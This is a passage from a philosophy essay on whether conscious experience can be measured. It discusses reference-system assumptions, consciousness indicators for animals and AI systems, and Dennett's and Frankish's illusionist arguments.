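Experience could also be out of reach without being fundamental. Clark (2019), in *Locating Consciousness*, holds that nobody can observe or measure another's experience, but he explains this by treating experience as the form in which a mind represents things, not as a basic ingredient of the world. In an example he borrows from Dennett, a person looks at a picture of a flag with green and white stripes and afterwards sees a red stripe that isn't there. Clark says the red is neither in the brain nor outside it. It belongs to the way the mind represents things, so we shouldn't expect to find it among the things represented, just as a walker doesn't expect to find a map's contour lines drawn on the hillside. Clark may be wrong, but his position is coherent. He still hopes that a science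 of representation will help explain why experience arises, so even a private phenomenon may be open to some evidence.

There is, however, a difference between experience and charge in Chalmers's own theory, and it might supply the missing premise. He writes that the psychophysical laws "will not interfere with physical laws", because physics already seems to form a closed system. Without its charge, a particle in a bubble chamber would go straight. Without her experience, the volunteer would apparently still press the button, since physical laws alone would account for the movement of her finger. Corcoran (2024), in *Measurement and mind*, a philosophy thesis from Keele University, notes that measurement involves physical interaction of some kind, and finds it inconceivable that anyone could reach into a mind and measure a feeling directly, as we do with physical properties. Together these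 ideas suggest a better argument than the one from fundamentality:

1. An instrument can measure something only if that thing makes a difference to the instrument.
2. Experience makes no difference to anything physical.
3. So no instrument can measure experience.

The first premise is too strong. A surveyor can calculate the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, even though the shadow does nothing to the pole. If a law connects two things, an instrument that responds to only one of them can still be used to measure the other. On Chalmers's theory, psychophysical laws connect physical processes to experience, so a brain scanner could measure experience indirectly if we knew those laws. They would be hard to establish, however. Surveyors trust their calculation partly because anyone can check it by measuring the shadow with a tape measure, and we have no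 comparable public check on experience.

The second premise is hard to accept because it means that the pain of a burn plays no part in making us pull the hand away. Chalmers doesn't insist on it, and allows that experience may turn out to have an important role in cognition. Searle thinks the idea that experience has no effects survives only because people assume that experience is not physical. The behaviour of molecules explains why a piston is solid, but it doesn't follow that the piston's solidity has no effect in the engine. For Searle, experience is a biological feature of the brain and has effects in the same way.

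Nagel goes further in a 2023 lecture included with the reissued essay. He suggests that thirst and the brain state that makes us drink may be a single state, mental from the inside and physical from the outside. If he is right, a scientist who measured the brain state would also be measuring the thirst. Nagel calls the idea "pure speculation" and says we would have reason to believe it only if a purely physical explanation of drinking proved impossible, or at least less good.

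Chalmers also thinks that third-person research can already tell us something about what experiences are like, which is more than Love allows. His principle of "structural coherence" holds that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that the brain makes available for controlling behaviour. For example, colour experiences vary in three ways (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Someone who knew only about the processing could therefore infer a good deal about how colour experiences are related. Chalmers suggests that such research might even tell us something, indirectly, about what it is like to be Nagel's bat. It would not reveal the redness of red, since two people whose colour experiences were swapped could share the whole structure.

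### Why Chalmers rules out a consciousness meter

Chalmers denies that anyone could build a device that measures consciousness directly, but his reason has little to do with consciousness being fundamental. In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1998), he imagines how easy research would be with such a device. Scientists could point it at a subject while recording brain activity, and see which experiences occur with which activity. He says there seem to be "principled reasons" why this can't happen, because we cannot directly access another person's experiences. He thinks people who believe that experience reduces to something physical face the same difficulty.

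Researchers therefore need what Chalmers calls pre-experimental bridging principles, which are rules for inferring experience from facts about behaviour or processing. The most common rule is to trust people's reports, but research on animals needs a broader one. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues had monkeys press bars to indicate what they saw. If a monkey could press a bar in response to a red light but could do nothing else with the information, we might suspect an unconscious reflex. Chalmers suggests that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour, which he calls "global availability".

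He reconstructs a typical study as a short argument:

1. Experience goes with global availability. (This is the bridging principle.)
2. Global availability goes with brain process N. (This is what the experiment finds.)
3. So experience goes with brain process N.

Laboratory work directly supports only the second line. The first rests on judgments about what counts as a conscious process and on what each of us knows from our own case. Chalmers grants that in practice researchers adjust their principles as they go along, but he doesn't think experiments on other people could test those principles, because the experimenters have no independent access to the subjects' experience.

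So we can't use N on its own to measure consciousness. In the 1990s, one popular candidate for N was a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the cortex. Chalmers says that a test tube producing the same rhythm would almost certainly not be conscious. The rhythm seemed important only because of its connection with availability, which would be missing in the test tube.

This argument helps Love less than one might expect. Chalmers calls reliance on verbal report a relatively "safe" assumption and thinks we have more than enough data to begin building a theory. He would compare rival theories by their simplicity, fit with the rest of science and ability to reproduce what we know from our own experience. But he accepts that no test open to all observers will ever be conclusive. Love's doubt about testing psychophysical laws therefore remains, since it isn't clear from what perspective anyone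 could test them.

One possible answer is that researchers can test such a law on themselves. A neuroscientist could note whether she experiences a flash when a colleague stimulates a particular part of her visual cortex. They could then swap places, and anyone who doubted the result could try it too. In one respect this is as repeatable as any experiment. But each person would confirm the law only in her own case, and an alien with no visual experience couldn't repeat the experiment at all. Love would say that this proves his point, because a scientific finding should be open to the alien too. Nagel would be more likely to say that our idea of a scientific finding is too narrow.

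### Who does the measuring?

The last argument starts from measurement itself. Tallis, in *In Measure Began Our Might*, a 2019 column for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, observes how much a person has to ignore in order to measure a vase. The colour of the ruler doesn't matter, nor do her mood or her reasons for measuring. Everything drops out except a number and a unit. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

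1. Measuring requires conscious subjects, who set aside most of what they experience and agree on what the remainder means.
2. Physics builds its picture of the world from the results of measurement.
3. That picture contains only magnitudes, so it has no place for the subjects who obtained them.
4. So natural science cannot make sense of the consciousness on which it depends.

Tallis stops there, but someone who wanted to show that experience is unmeasurable would add that we can't measure whatever makes all measurement possible.

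In everyday terms, an apple is red, round and sweet. Clark says a scientist might instead record its acidity, its mass, how it reflects light and the concentration of certain esters. Tallis thinks it unsurprising that physicists find no purpose, colour or point of view in the universe, since physics advanced by setting them aside. Searle says that scientists separated the feeling of heat from the motion of molecules and kept the word "heat" for the motion. They can't do the same with experience, because the feeling is what they want to explain.

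The success of physics in explaining everything else doesn't show that it will explain experience in the same way. But one method may be able to study what another leaves out. A physicist with a thermometer ignores how warm the bathwater feels, while a psychologist can ask the bather. The history of physics doesn't settle whether the bather's answer measures the feeling.

Tallis also appeals to Einstein, who was troubled that relativity treats measuring rods and clocks as different in kind from everything else. But Einstein thought that, strictly speaking, the theory should describe rods and clocks as arrangements of atoms, like other objects, and he seems to have regarded their special status as a defect in the theory. Tallis thinks they must keep that status because they are inseparable from the people who use them.

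The added premise, that a precondition of measurement can't itself be measured, is false as it stands. Tallis himself gives a counterexample. People used to measure buildings in cubits, the length of a forearm, and much later somebody measured the forearm with a tape. Opticians also need eyes to examine eyes, but this isn't circular, because an optician uses her own eyes to examine somebody else's.

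A defender of the argument might answer that the optician examines the patient's lens and retina but never the patient's seeing, and that the tape measures the length of the forearm but not what it is like to have one. That may well be true, but it repeats Nagel's point about viewpoints and is no longer about preconditions. In the masking experiment, the experimenter has to be conscious to read the results, but she is asking about the volunteer's experience. Her own consciousness doesn't prevent her from finding out whether the volunteer saw the disc.

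## The case for assuming a conscious reference system

An experimenter who treats a volunteer's report of seeing something as evidence about her experience already believes that she has experiences and that her reports depend on them. He can't prove either belief. Gamez thinks researchers should stop trying to prove such beliefs, state them as assumptions, and measure consciousness on that basis.

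Gamez defines a "platinum standard system" as a physical system that researchers assume to be conscious at least some of the time. The name comes from the platinum-iridium metre bar. Researchers study how this reference system's experiences relate to its physical states, then use what they learn to draw conclusions about other systems. Gamez introduced the idea in a 2014 paper and revised it in a 2018 book, where he makes six assumptions about reference systems to set aside sceptical worries.

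| | What Gamez assumes | The worry |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | During an experiment, the subject's reports vary with her experience. | She may be lying, or her experience may have nothing to do with her behaviour. |
| A2 | During an experiment, she could report any experience she has and any aspect of it. | She may have experiences that no report could reveal. |
| A3 | By natural law, physically identical reference systems have indistinguishable experiences. | The same brain state might come with red in one person and turquoise in another. |
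| A4 | The normally functioning adult human brain is a reference system. | Other people may be zombies. |
| A5 | Every physical change has a physical cause. | Reporting an experience might require a push from outside physics. |
| A6 | The brain activity that accompanies an experience starts the chain of causes leading to the report. | If experience pushes nothing, reports may not be about it. |

A1 is a weaker assumption than it may seem. It requires only a statistical connection between reports and experience, which may be loose and needs to hold only during experiments.

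To show why he needs A2, Gamez imagines researchers who have found brain activity that occurs when, and only when, their subject's reports indicate that he is conscious. A journal rejects their paper. One reviewer suggests that the subject might have several consciousnesses, another that his experience might have features he could never report, and a third that he might be conscious even when he reports nothing.

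A5 and A6 work together. For Gamez, a physical cause passes on some conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. A moving car knocks a man down by transferring momentum to him. Heat from the engine also reaches him, but it transfers too little energy to do so. In this sense of "cause", an experience could make a neuron fire only by passing it a conserved quantity, and if A5 is true, only a physical thing can do that.

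Gamez doesn't want to assume that experience is physical, so he attributes the report of an experience to the experience's *correlate*. This is the smallest set of physical structures or events that is present whenever the experience is and absent whenever it isn't. The report can then carry information about the experience even if the experience causes nothing, as in the example of the surveyor and the shadow.

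### A red patch

People can't describe a whole experience, because it changes as soon as they begin to speak. Gamez recommends asking a yes-or-no question about a very brief experience, then recreating the experience and asking another.

1. The researchers recruit a healthy adult and assume that she is conscious (A4).
2. She looks at a small cross on a screen. A picture replaces it for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for her to become conscious of the picture but too short for her to move her eyes. She presses a button if there is a red patch at the bottom left. In effect, she is reporting that the patch looks roughly like the things she saw when she learned the word "red". The researchers take the press as evidence that she experienced red (A1).
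3. On other trials she doesn't press, and the researchers conclude that she had no experience of a red patch. This depends on the assumption that she could have reported one (A2).
4. They find a pattern of brain activity that occurs whenever she reports red and at no other time. They also check that it helps to cause the press. If physical causes fully account for the press (A5) and the correlate comes first among them (A6), activity that has no influence on her finger can't be the correlate.
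5. They find the same pattern in a second volunteer and conclude that he had the same colour experience (A3).

A3 isn't enough for the last step, because it covers only physically identical systems, and no two people have identical brains. Gamez infers that similar brains will have similar experiences, but A3 doesn't imply this. A light can depend entirely on its switch, yet two switches whose positions differ by a millimetre can leave one light on and the other off. Gamez also states A3 for correlates alone, so that identical correlates come with indistinguishable experiences. This helps only if the researchers know which differences between the two volunteers' brain activity they can ignore. They have to make a seventh assumption, which seems reasonable, that small differences between healthy adults don't make a large difference to experience.

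### A starting point that researchers can revise

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019) treats the idea of a reference system more formally. Kleiner argues that every experiment on consciousness presupposes a choice of organisms that the experimenters consider conscious. He calls this class *C* and treats it as a primitive notion, but researchers can change the choice as their theories improve. A good theory may eventually allow them to determine which organisms have experiences.

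Allowing revision makes the starting point less dogmatic, but revision has a limit. A theory based on human adults might give researchers good reason to count octopuses as conscious too. It could hardly give them good reason to stop counting human adults, because its evidence consists of what those adults reported, and those reports would give no reason to believe the theory if the adults had no experiences.

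Kleiner also avoids assuming that people's colour experiences match. He calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method can establish that two subjects in *C* share it. Colour is one of his examples, because two people's experiences of it might differ even if they use the same words and show similar brain activity. He therefore works with the labels people give their experiences, and with relations between experiences, such as similarity, which people can communicate.

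Suppose, for example, that Anna and Ben each experience three shades of grey and can communicate only which shade lies between the other two. Anna numbers hers 1, 2 and 3 from darkest to lightest. If Ben numbers his from lightest to darkest, they will never discover the difference, because 2 lies between 1 and 3 either way. So "shade 2" must be the middle shade for both, even though "shade 1" may be the darkest for Anna and the lightest for Ben.

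Swapping 1 and 3 is an automorphism, a relabelling that leaves all the communicable relations unchanged. The labels 1 and 3 therefore form one equivalence class, and 2 forms another. For Kleiner, these classes are what different people can refer to in common. If Anna and Ben could also communicate which of two shades was darker, swapping 1 and 3 would change that relation, and all three labels would have a shared meaning.

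When one of Kleiner's classes contains more than one label, ordinary scientific methods can't determine which of the labelled experiences a person is having. Gamez's assumption fills this gap. Kleiner thinks a mathematical theory could go further than these methods by linking individual labels to physical states, as long as its laws still hold when people relabel their experiences.

### How neutral is the starting point?

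Because of A2, Gamez's starting point is not neutral. Panpsychists believe that experience, or some simpler precursor of it, is present in all fundamental physical things. Gamez acknowledges that if all matter were conscious all the time, a brain in dreamless sleep would have experiences that the sleeper couldn't report, and A2 would be false. No experiment that relied on A2 could support that kind of panpsychism, because the researchers would assume that every report of no experience was correct.

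The conflict doesn't extend to every form of panpsychism, however. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, note that panpsychists don't generally think everything has conscious experiences. They tend to think the mental aspects of particles combine into experiences only in a few large things, such as human beings. Someone with that view could accept that a sleeping brain has no experiences.

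Accepting A2 also means prejudging some disputes unrelated to panpsychism. Rosseinsky (2015), in a comment also titled *The measurement of consciousness*, argues that people can't fully report certain details of their experience, and that by assuming they can, Gamez leaves his approach unable to address some of the field's central controversies. For example, accepting A2 settles in advance whether we experience more than we can report. Someone who glances at a crowded street may experience most of it in detail, while attention selects only a small part for memory and speech. Butlin and colleagues regard the question as open.

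Gamez can reply that A2 doesn't require anyone to report everything at once. The experimenter could have asked about any part of the street, even if there was time to ask about only one. That answers the complaint that reports are always incomplete, but not the objection that certain parts of an experience can never be reported, whatever the experimenter asks.

Gamez's more general reply is that the results of the science of consciousness are true "given these assumptions". This is honest, but it doesn't justify choosing these assumptions over others. Someone could choose Gamez's kitten program as the reference system, assume that its printed answers reflect its experience, and obtain results that were just as true given those assumptions. The adult human brain is a better choice because each researcher has one and knows that it comes with experiences. Gamez starts from his own case, about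 which he is certain, and assumes that other healthy adults are like him, rather than simply stipulating that the reference system is conscious.

Some assumptions also matter more than others. If A2 is false, the researchers in the red-patch experiment have still found the brain activity that accompanies reportable experiences of red, which is most of what they wanted, whereas if A1 is false, they have learned only about button-pressing.

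### From people to fish

Gamez would find the correlates of experience in human adults, then look for them in other systems. He imagines that the correlates turn out to be patterns of electromagnetic waves. Silicon chips that produced the same waves as someone's brain would then have the same experiences, and so would a dropped phone that produced those waves by chance.

But experiments on healthy adults may not reveal exactly what the correlate is. Electromagnetic waves, firing neurons and living cells occur together in their brains, so it is hard to tell which of them belong to the correlate. Gamez accepts that conclusions about non-human systems will be less accurate, because adult human brains may not display every relationship between consciousness and the physical world.

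Browning and Veit explain why even an indicator that works well in people may mislead us about other creatures. One of their examples is trace conditioning, in which a tone sounds and, after a short pause, a puff of air hits the subject's eye. After enough repetitions, the subject blinks at the tone alone. People seem to learn such associations across a pause only if they are conscious of the first stimulus. When experimenters mask that stimulus, nobody learns. But if a fish learned to link a flash of light with something unpleasant that followed after a pause, it might still not be conscious.

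Browning and Veit would say that the human studies compared the wrong things. An *unconscious* process goes on outside awareness in a being that has experiences, while a *nonconscious* process goes on in a being that has none. The human studies showed that our unconscious processes can't produce trace conditioning, but the question about the fish is whether a nonconscious animal's processes could. Browning and Veit call this the indicator validity problem.

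They compare it to looking for signs of life by studying living and dead organisms. Dead organisms usually decompose and living ones don't, but anyone who concluded that whatever isn't decomposing is alive would have to count rocks as living.

We can also be wrong to dismiss a behaviour as evidence of consciousness because people can carry it out unconsciously. Some people drive home and can't remember the journey, which seems to show that complex behaviour doesn't require consciousness. But perhaps only a conscious being could have learned to drive in the first place.

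Even if trace conditioning perfectly distinguished conscious from nonconscious people, we would also need a reason to think it worked for fish. Browning and Veit argue that animals with nervous systems similar to ours and a shared evolutionary history probably produce experiences in similar ways, if they have them. This argument is stronger for dogs than for fish, which are more distantly related to us and have no neocortex, the brain region that some scientists think consciousness requires. According to Browning and Veit, the philosopher Matthias Michel concludes that we should remain agnostic about fish.

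A more hopeful proposal is to combine several kinds of evidence, such as trace conditioning, avoidance of harmful things and sufficiently complex neural circuits, that rest on different background assumptions. Avoidance proves little by itself, since bacteria move away from acid, but consciousness might be the best explanation of all three together.

This is a sensible strategy, but its success depends on whether the assumptions are in fact different. Browning and Veit say that almost all current indicators rely on the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing in people. If that contrast is misleading, several tests that share it could all be wrong. While the uncertainty lasts, they recommend a precautionary principle, under which we treat an animal as conscious when there is reasonable evidence that it may be. This principle is meant to avoid harm and doesn't improve the measurements.

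### From people to machines

Machines don't share our evolutionary history or anatomy, so Browning and Veit doubt that any current indicator of human consciousness works for machines. All the cases of consciousness we know of come from life on Earth, and we can't tell which of their shared features are essential. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* gives the example of the "global effect", a brain response to a break in a longer pattern of sounds. Its author has used the effect to argue about when consciousness emerges in human development, but thinks that finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence that the system was conscious.

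Butlin and colleagues try to get round this by studying how a system works. They think behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness in AI, because developers can train a system to imitate people while it works very differently inside. Instead they take scientific theories of human consciousness and derive 14 "indicator properties" from them. Four come from global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it enters a central workspace and is available to the whole system. A system meets all four if it has

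- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, so that information has to compete for entry
- a broadcast that makes the contents of the workspace available to every module
- a form of attention that lets the workspace call on one module after another to carry out a complex task

Butlin and colleagues think a system is more likely to be conscious the more of the 14 properties it has. In 2023 they found no strong candidates among the systems they examined, but thought developers could build systems with many of the properties using existing techniques.

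The method depends on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If this view is true, what a system is made of matters only because it affects which computations the system can perform. Butlin and colleagues adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis, partly because it makes findings about brains relevant to computers. They admit that if it is false, indicators that work in people may not work in AI.

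They also mention Chalmers's influential argument for it. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced a woman's neurons with artificial parts that did the same job. Her behaviour would stay the same throughout. If her experience changed radically, she would act as though she hadn't noticed, which seems implausible. But she would act the same way whether or not her experience had changed, so her behaviour is no evidence that it hadn't. The argument rests on our sense that nobody could overlook such a change.

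Butlin and colleagues also rely on a reference system. The theories behind their indicators come mostly from studies of healthy adults, in which researchers treat people's reports as a good guide to their experience. In Gamez's terms, Butlin and colleagues assume A4 and A1, and they add computational functionalism to apply the indicators to machines.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, try to manage without that addition. They describe any system at five levels of detail:

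1. its behaviour
2. the computations that produce the behaviour
3. the way its physical parts affect one another
4. the workings of a living body
5. the interaction between that body and its surroundings

A more detailed description determines the less detailed ones, but not the other way round. For example, two computers may both sort a list of names (level 1) using different algorithms (level 2), and a person with index cards could follow either algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues treat many disputes about consciousness as disputes about the *critical level*, which is the least detailed description that still includes everything relevant to experience. Computational functionalists choose level 2. Others, who think only living bodies can be conscious, choose level 4.

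A person who is unsure can divide her confidence among the levels. Her overall estimate is then a weighted average,

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅,

where *w* is her confidence that a level is the critical one, and *p* is how probable she thinks it is, given the evidence, that the system is conscious if she is right about that level. Suppose that a chatbot gets 0.9 at level 2 and 0.05 at level 4. Someone who divides her confidence equally between those two levels arrives at 0.475. If she puts only a tenth of her confidence in level 2 and the rest in level 4, she gets 0.135, although nothing about the chatbot has changed.

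In trials of the full model, Chandaria and colleagues obtained 1.00 for a human and 0.00 for a thermostat. Their results for current large language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and which levels they favoured. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an empirical finding about how likely such systems are to be conscious.

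The human and the thermostat serve as reference systems for checking the model. A model that gave the human a low score would have failed, so this approach also assumes that the human is conscious and that the thermostat is not.

Chandaria and colleagues say they assume only that a discoverable, lawlike connection exists between a system's observable properties and its experience. They set aside views that deny this, without claiming those views are false. One is mysterianism, the view that the connection exists but human minds can't grasp it. Another is epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects. They argue that if experience had no effects, it would leave no evidence from which anyone could discover the connection.

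Neither Gamez nor Chandaria and colleagues start from neutral assumptions, and they exclude different theories. Gamez's assumptions allow for epiphenomenalism, because a report can reflect an experience if the experience's correlate causes the report. Chandaria and colleagues accept panpsychism, but A2 excludes versions in which all matter is always conscious. Chandaria and colleagues also accept forms of dualism in which laws connect brains to experience. Chalmers proposes such laws but leaves open whether experience has any effects, so it is unclear whether they would accept his theory.

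Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, identifies a gap that remains even if the human evidence is excellent. (He is not the neuroscientist Christof Koch.) Let *C* now stand for "the system is conscious" and *I* for "it has the indicator". Then

*P*(*C* | *I*) / *P*(not *C* | *I*) = [*P*(*C*) / *P*(not *C*)] × [*P*(*I* | *C*) / *P*(*I* | not *C*)].

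The last factor measures how strongly the indicator counts as evidence. Suppose an indicator is nine times as common in conscious human states as in unconscious ones. If the same factor applied to machines, someone who thought a machine had a 10% chance of being conscious would raise her estimate to 50% after finding the indicator in it. If the indicator were equally common in conscious and nonconscious machines, the factor would be one and her estimate should stay at 10%. Nobody knows the right factor for machines, because researchers have not independently established which machines, if any, are conscious.

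Computational functionalism could justify using the human figure, but Florentin Koch points out that researchers would still have to show that the machine shares the relevant organisation, not just a loose resemblance to it. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* also questions whether we can judge that a particular AI system is conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that agnosticism is the only justified position, because our verdicts ought to rest on evidence. Agnosticism needn't mean treating every machine alike. Even Love, who thinks science can't settle such questions, is confident that a calculator isn't conscious.

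Florentin Koch suggests testing part of the assumption by studying systems that lie between brains and ordinary computers, such as lab-grown neurons connected to a simulated environment, or chips that imitate the way neurons work. Researchers could change one feature at a time, such as the material or the timing of signals, and see whether several indicators continued to agree. If the indicators stopped agreeing, there would be less reason to trust them in machines. Continued agreement would remove one objection, but the indicators might all be tracking something other than experience.

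## The case that nothing is left over once reports and behaviour are explained

Even if every indicator of consciousness agreed, someone could still worry that they all measured something other than experience. The worry assumes that experience is a further thing, which could be missing even after scientists had explained everything a person says, does and is disposed to do. Dennett (1988) argues in *Quining Qualia* that there is no such further thing.

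He accepts that conscious experience, such as tasting coffee or feeling pain, is real and has properties. But he argues against *qualia*, the term philosophers use for the ways things taste, look or feel to someone. They traditionally take qualia to be impossible to describe fully, intrinsic (they are what they are whatever their causes and effects), private, and known directly by the person who has them. No third-person method could measure a property with all these features. If experience has no such properties, this obstacle to measuring it disappears.

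### Reports as data about how things seem

Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, recommends a method that he calls heterophenomenology, meaning the study of how things seem to somebody else. In the masking experiment, it would go like this:

1. The researchers record what the volunteer does, such as the sounds she makes and the buttons she presses.
2. They interpret these as statements. A press of "seen" means that she saw a disc.
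3. From the statements they compile a catalogue of what she believes about her experience. They take no position on whether the beliefs are true, just as someone can say what happens in a novel without asking whether it really happened.
4. They try to explain why she has these beliefs, using recordings of her brain and facts about her surroundings.

The volunteer has complete authority over how things seem to her, but none over what is going on inside her. If she says that part of her experience is indescribable, the researchers add this to the catalogue. They then have to explain either why it is indescribable or why she wrongly thinks so. Dennett admits that the attitude is odd. If she burst into the laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that she believed it was.

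The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that the primary data are experiences themselves, not judgments about them. Dennett replies that if the volunteer has experiences she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to the experimenter. If she believes she has experiences that she doesn't have, the belief is what needs explaining. This is a good reason to start from beliefs, and it answers Love, who asks what first-person reports are evidence of if not qualia. But it doesn't show that experience never goes beyond belief. Someone glancing at a crowded street might experience more than she believes she does.

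Dennett thinks psychologists already work this way. In one experiment, Roger Shepard and his students showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. Most people said they rotated one of the drawings in their imagination. Their response times rose steadily with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the image at about 60 degrees per second. Shepard wouldn't have needed to run the experiment if psychologists simply trusted such reports.

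Chalmers disagrees, since he thinks scientists normally trust reports. But when Dennett challenged him to name an experiment that heterophenomenology would forbid, Chalmers conceded that both approaches allow the same experiments and differ only in how they interpret the results. So the method is neutral, as Dennett intended. Dennett needs a separate argument to show that nothing is left over once the catalogue has been explained.

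### Two coffee tasters

In one thought experiment in *Quining Qualia*, Chase and Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House to make sure its flavour stays the same. Both loved the coffee when they started about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes just as it always did, but he has become more sophisticated and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but the coffee no longer tastes the same to him, so something must have gone wrong with his taste buds.

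Either man could be mistaken. Chase's sense of taste may have drifted too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may misremember the old flavour, much as people who revisit a childhood classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Or each man may have changed a little in both ways.

Tests would help in extreme cases. If Chase can't recognise a coffee that he sipped a few minutes ago, we should doubt what he says about a flavour from six years ago. A fault in the nerves from Sanborn's tongue would support his story. But whatever the men say or do depends on both the taste and their reaction to it, so behavioural tests can't separate small changes in one from small changes in the other. Introspection can't separate them either, because Chase's private judgment about the taste also depends on both.

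Dennett then imagines that surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts, until he passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists discover that the adjustment took place where his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, but his memories have changed to match and he no longer notices. Or perhaps the comparison happens before the taste arises, and sugar tastes sweet again. The physiologists can establish the order of events in his brain, but not where in that order the quale appears. Chase can't tell them either, because both possibilities would seem the same to him.

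Dennett concludes that Chase has no direct knowledge of changes in his qualia, because either no one can know about them, including Chase, or he must learn about them from outside tests, as he might use a thermometer to find out whether he has a fever.

A defender of qualia can say that Chase knows exactly how the coffee tastes *now* and merely has a poor memory. Dennett answers that there is little point in claiming this knowledge if nothing follows from it, not even whether Chase is in Sanborn's position. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, since someone can know she is in pain without knowing whether yesterday's pain was worse.

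Some facts may also be impossible to discover now, like the number of raindrops in a long-past shower, though somebody standing in the rain could at least have tried to count them. But even a complete record of Chase's brain and everything he said at the time would leave both possibilities open. Chalmers's psychophysical laws might settle the matter, if anyone could test them. The example of the coffee tasters therefore shows that someone who believes in qualia may have to accept differences in experience that even the person concerned can't detect, though it doesn't prove that qualia don't exist.

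### Explaining the illusion

Most people still feel that the taste of coffee has a private, indescribable quality. Illusionists think this conviction is what needs explaining. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares the problem to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to make room for it, show that a known force such as electromagnetism was responsible, or look for the trick. Chalmers's approach to experience resembles the first response, while most physicalists take the second and illusionists the third.

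On Frankish's account, someone tasting coffee is in a complicated brain state that carries information about the coffee and sets off memories, desires and emotions. When she introspects, she can recognise the state but can't make out all this detail, so she represents it as having a single, simple feel. The physical property she misrepresents in this way, which Frankish calls "quasi-phenomenal", is real and not mysterious.

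Frankish borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a Penrose triangle, a solid figure that can't exist in three dimensions. From any other angle the illusion vanishes. But we can't look at our own experience from another angle. Frankish doesn't expect people who accept illusionism to stop having the impression, any more than people stop seeing a visual illusion once they understand it.

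Chandaria and colleagues distinguish Frankish's view from the more drastic eliminativism of philosophers such as the Churchlands, who deny that the mental states in question exist. Frankish accepts that pains and perceptions exist and rejects only the special quality that people attribute to them.

Frankish takes one of his arguments from Chalmers, who acknowledges its force but doesn't accept its conclusion. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs by causes unrelated to UFOs, their belief is no evidence that UFOs exist. Many philosophers who think experience is non-physical also accept that physical causes fully explain what people say about it. A zombie would insist with just as much conviction that it had experiences. So our own conviction is no evidence of anything non-physical.

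The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks that experience is a brain process, because then the experience may be among the causes of the belief. Frankish instead asks such people a different question. If the taste of coffee isn't private, intrinsic or indescribable, what is left of its "feel" beyond people's disposition to believe in one? He doubts that they can answer without becoming illusionists.

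### Starting from what people say

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer in the online "rationalist" community, is associated with a similar approach. The forum post *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* quotes and criticises some of his remarks. In the comments, a reader named Nate gives a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning that is clearer than the quotations.

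Nate advises starting with what causes people to talk about consciousness, rather than with what consciousness is, since the word may turn out to be a label for our own confusion. People's words are physical events, and they need explaining even if the concept is confused. A researcher could list everything people say on the subject, including the claim that red has an indescribable redness and schoolchildren's suspicion that a friend's green might not be the same as theirs. The next step is to find an algorithm that would produce the same claims *for the same reasons*.

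The last condition is important. Gamez's kitten program prints "Yes" only because somebody wrote a line of code to make it do so. People have other reasons for their claims. Nate thinks that someone who understood those reasons in detail would understand experience as well as one can understand a watch by seeing how its gears move the hands. That person could then decide how much of the old concept of experience to keep, as physicists did with heat, though Searle denies that scientists can treat experience the same way.

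On Nate's reading, Yudkowsky thinks that much of the concept will survive, so he isn't an illusionist in Frankish's sense. Yudkowsky also thinks the algorithm must model itself. He says he would be truly shocked to find that newborn babies are sentient, and he isn't completely sure that people are conscious when they are absorbed in what they are doing. The post points out that human brains do many other strange things, such as predicting their own input and combining the senses, and asks why self-modelling alone should matter. Nate answers that Yudkowsky has worked out many of the algorithm's components but hasn't listed them, so other people can't check them.

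The method is more convincing than the conclusion about babies. Nate himself says that a creature could be conscious without making claims about consciousness. If so, a perfect explanation of why adults make such claims might still leave us unsure what to look for in a baby or a chicken.

Other writers have tried to explain why people find consciousness so puzzling, a task Chalmers calls the meta-problem. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces the puzzle to our strong desire to be understood. On this account, people invented mime, language and art to express their inner states, and came to expect that others could understand them perfectly. When that expectation fails, they conclude that an unbridgeable gap must separate experience from the physical world. Shabasson (2021) suggests that the illusion is a disposition to draw mistaken inferences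 when we introspect.

### What there would be to measure

If Dennett and Frankish are right, everything real about consciousness can be measured in principle. That includes the state of a person's brain, what she can tell apart, what she remembers, and what she believes about her experience. Dennett compares attributing a belief to someone with stating an engine's horsepower, which accurately describes what the engine can do but isn't a part inside it.

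Third-person evidence could also settle questions that the subject can't. In experiments on masked priming, researchers flash a word such as "cold" or "scared" and immediately cover it. People say they saw no word, but they are more likely to complete "fri–" as "frigid" after "cold" and as "fright" after "scared". Either they saw the word and instantly forgot it, or they never consciously saw it, and they can't tell which by introspection. Dennett suggests that a well-supported theory might settle the question. If in every other situation people could make that kind of discrimination only consciously, this would be a fairly good reason to think they had seen the word and forgotten it. The subjects would then learn from the scientists what they had been conscious of.

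A brain index could correct a patient's report in the same way, and researchers could find out by ordinary means whether it was a good index.

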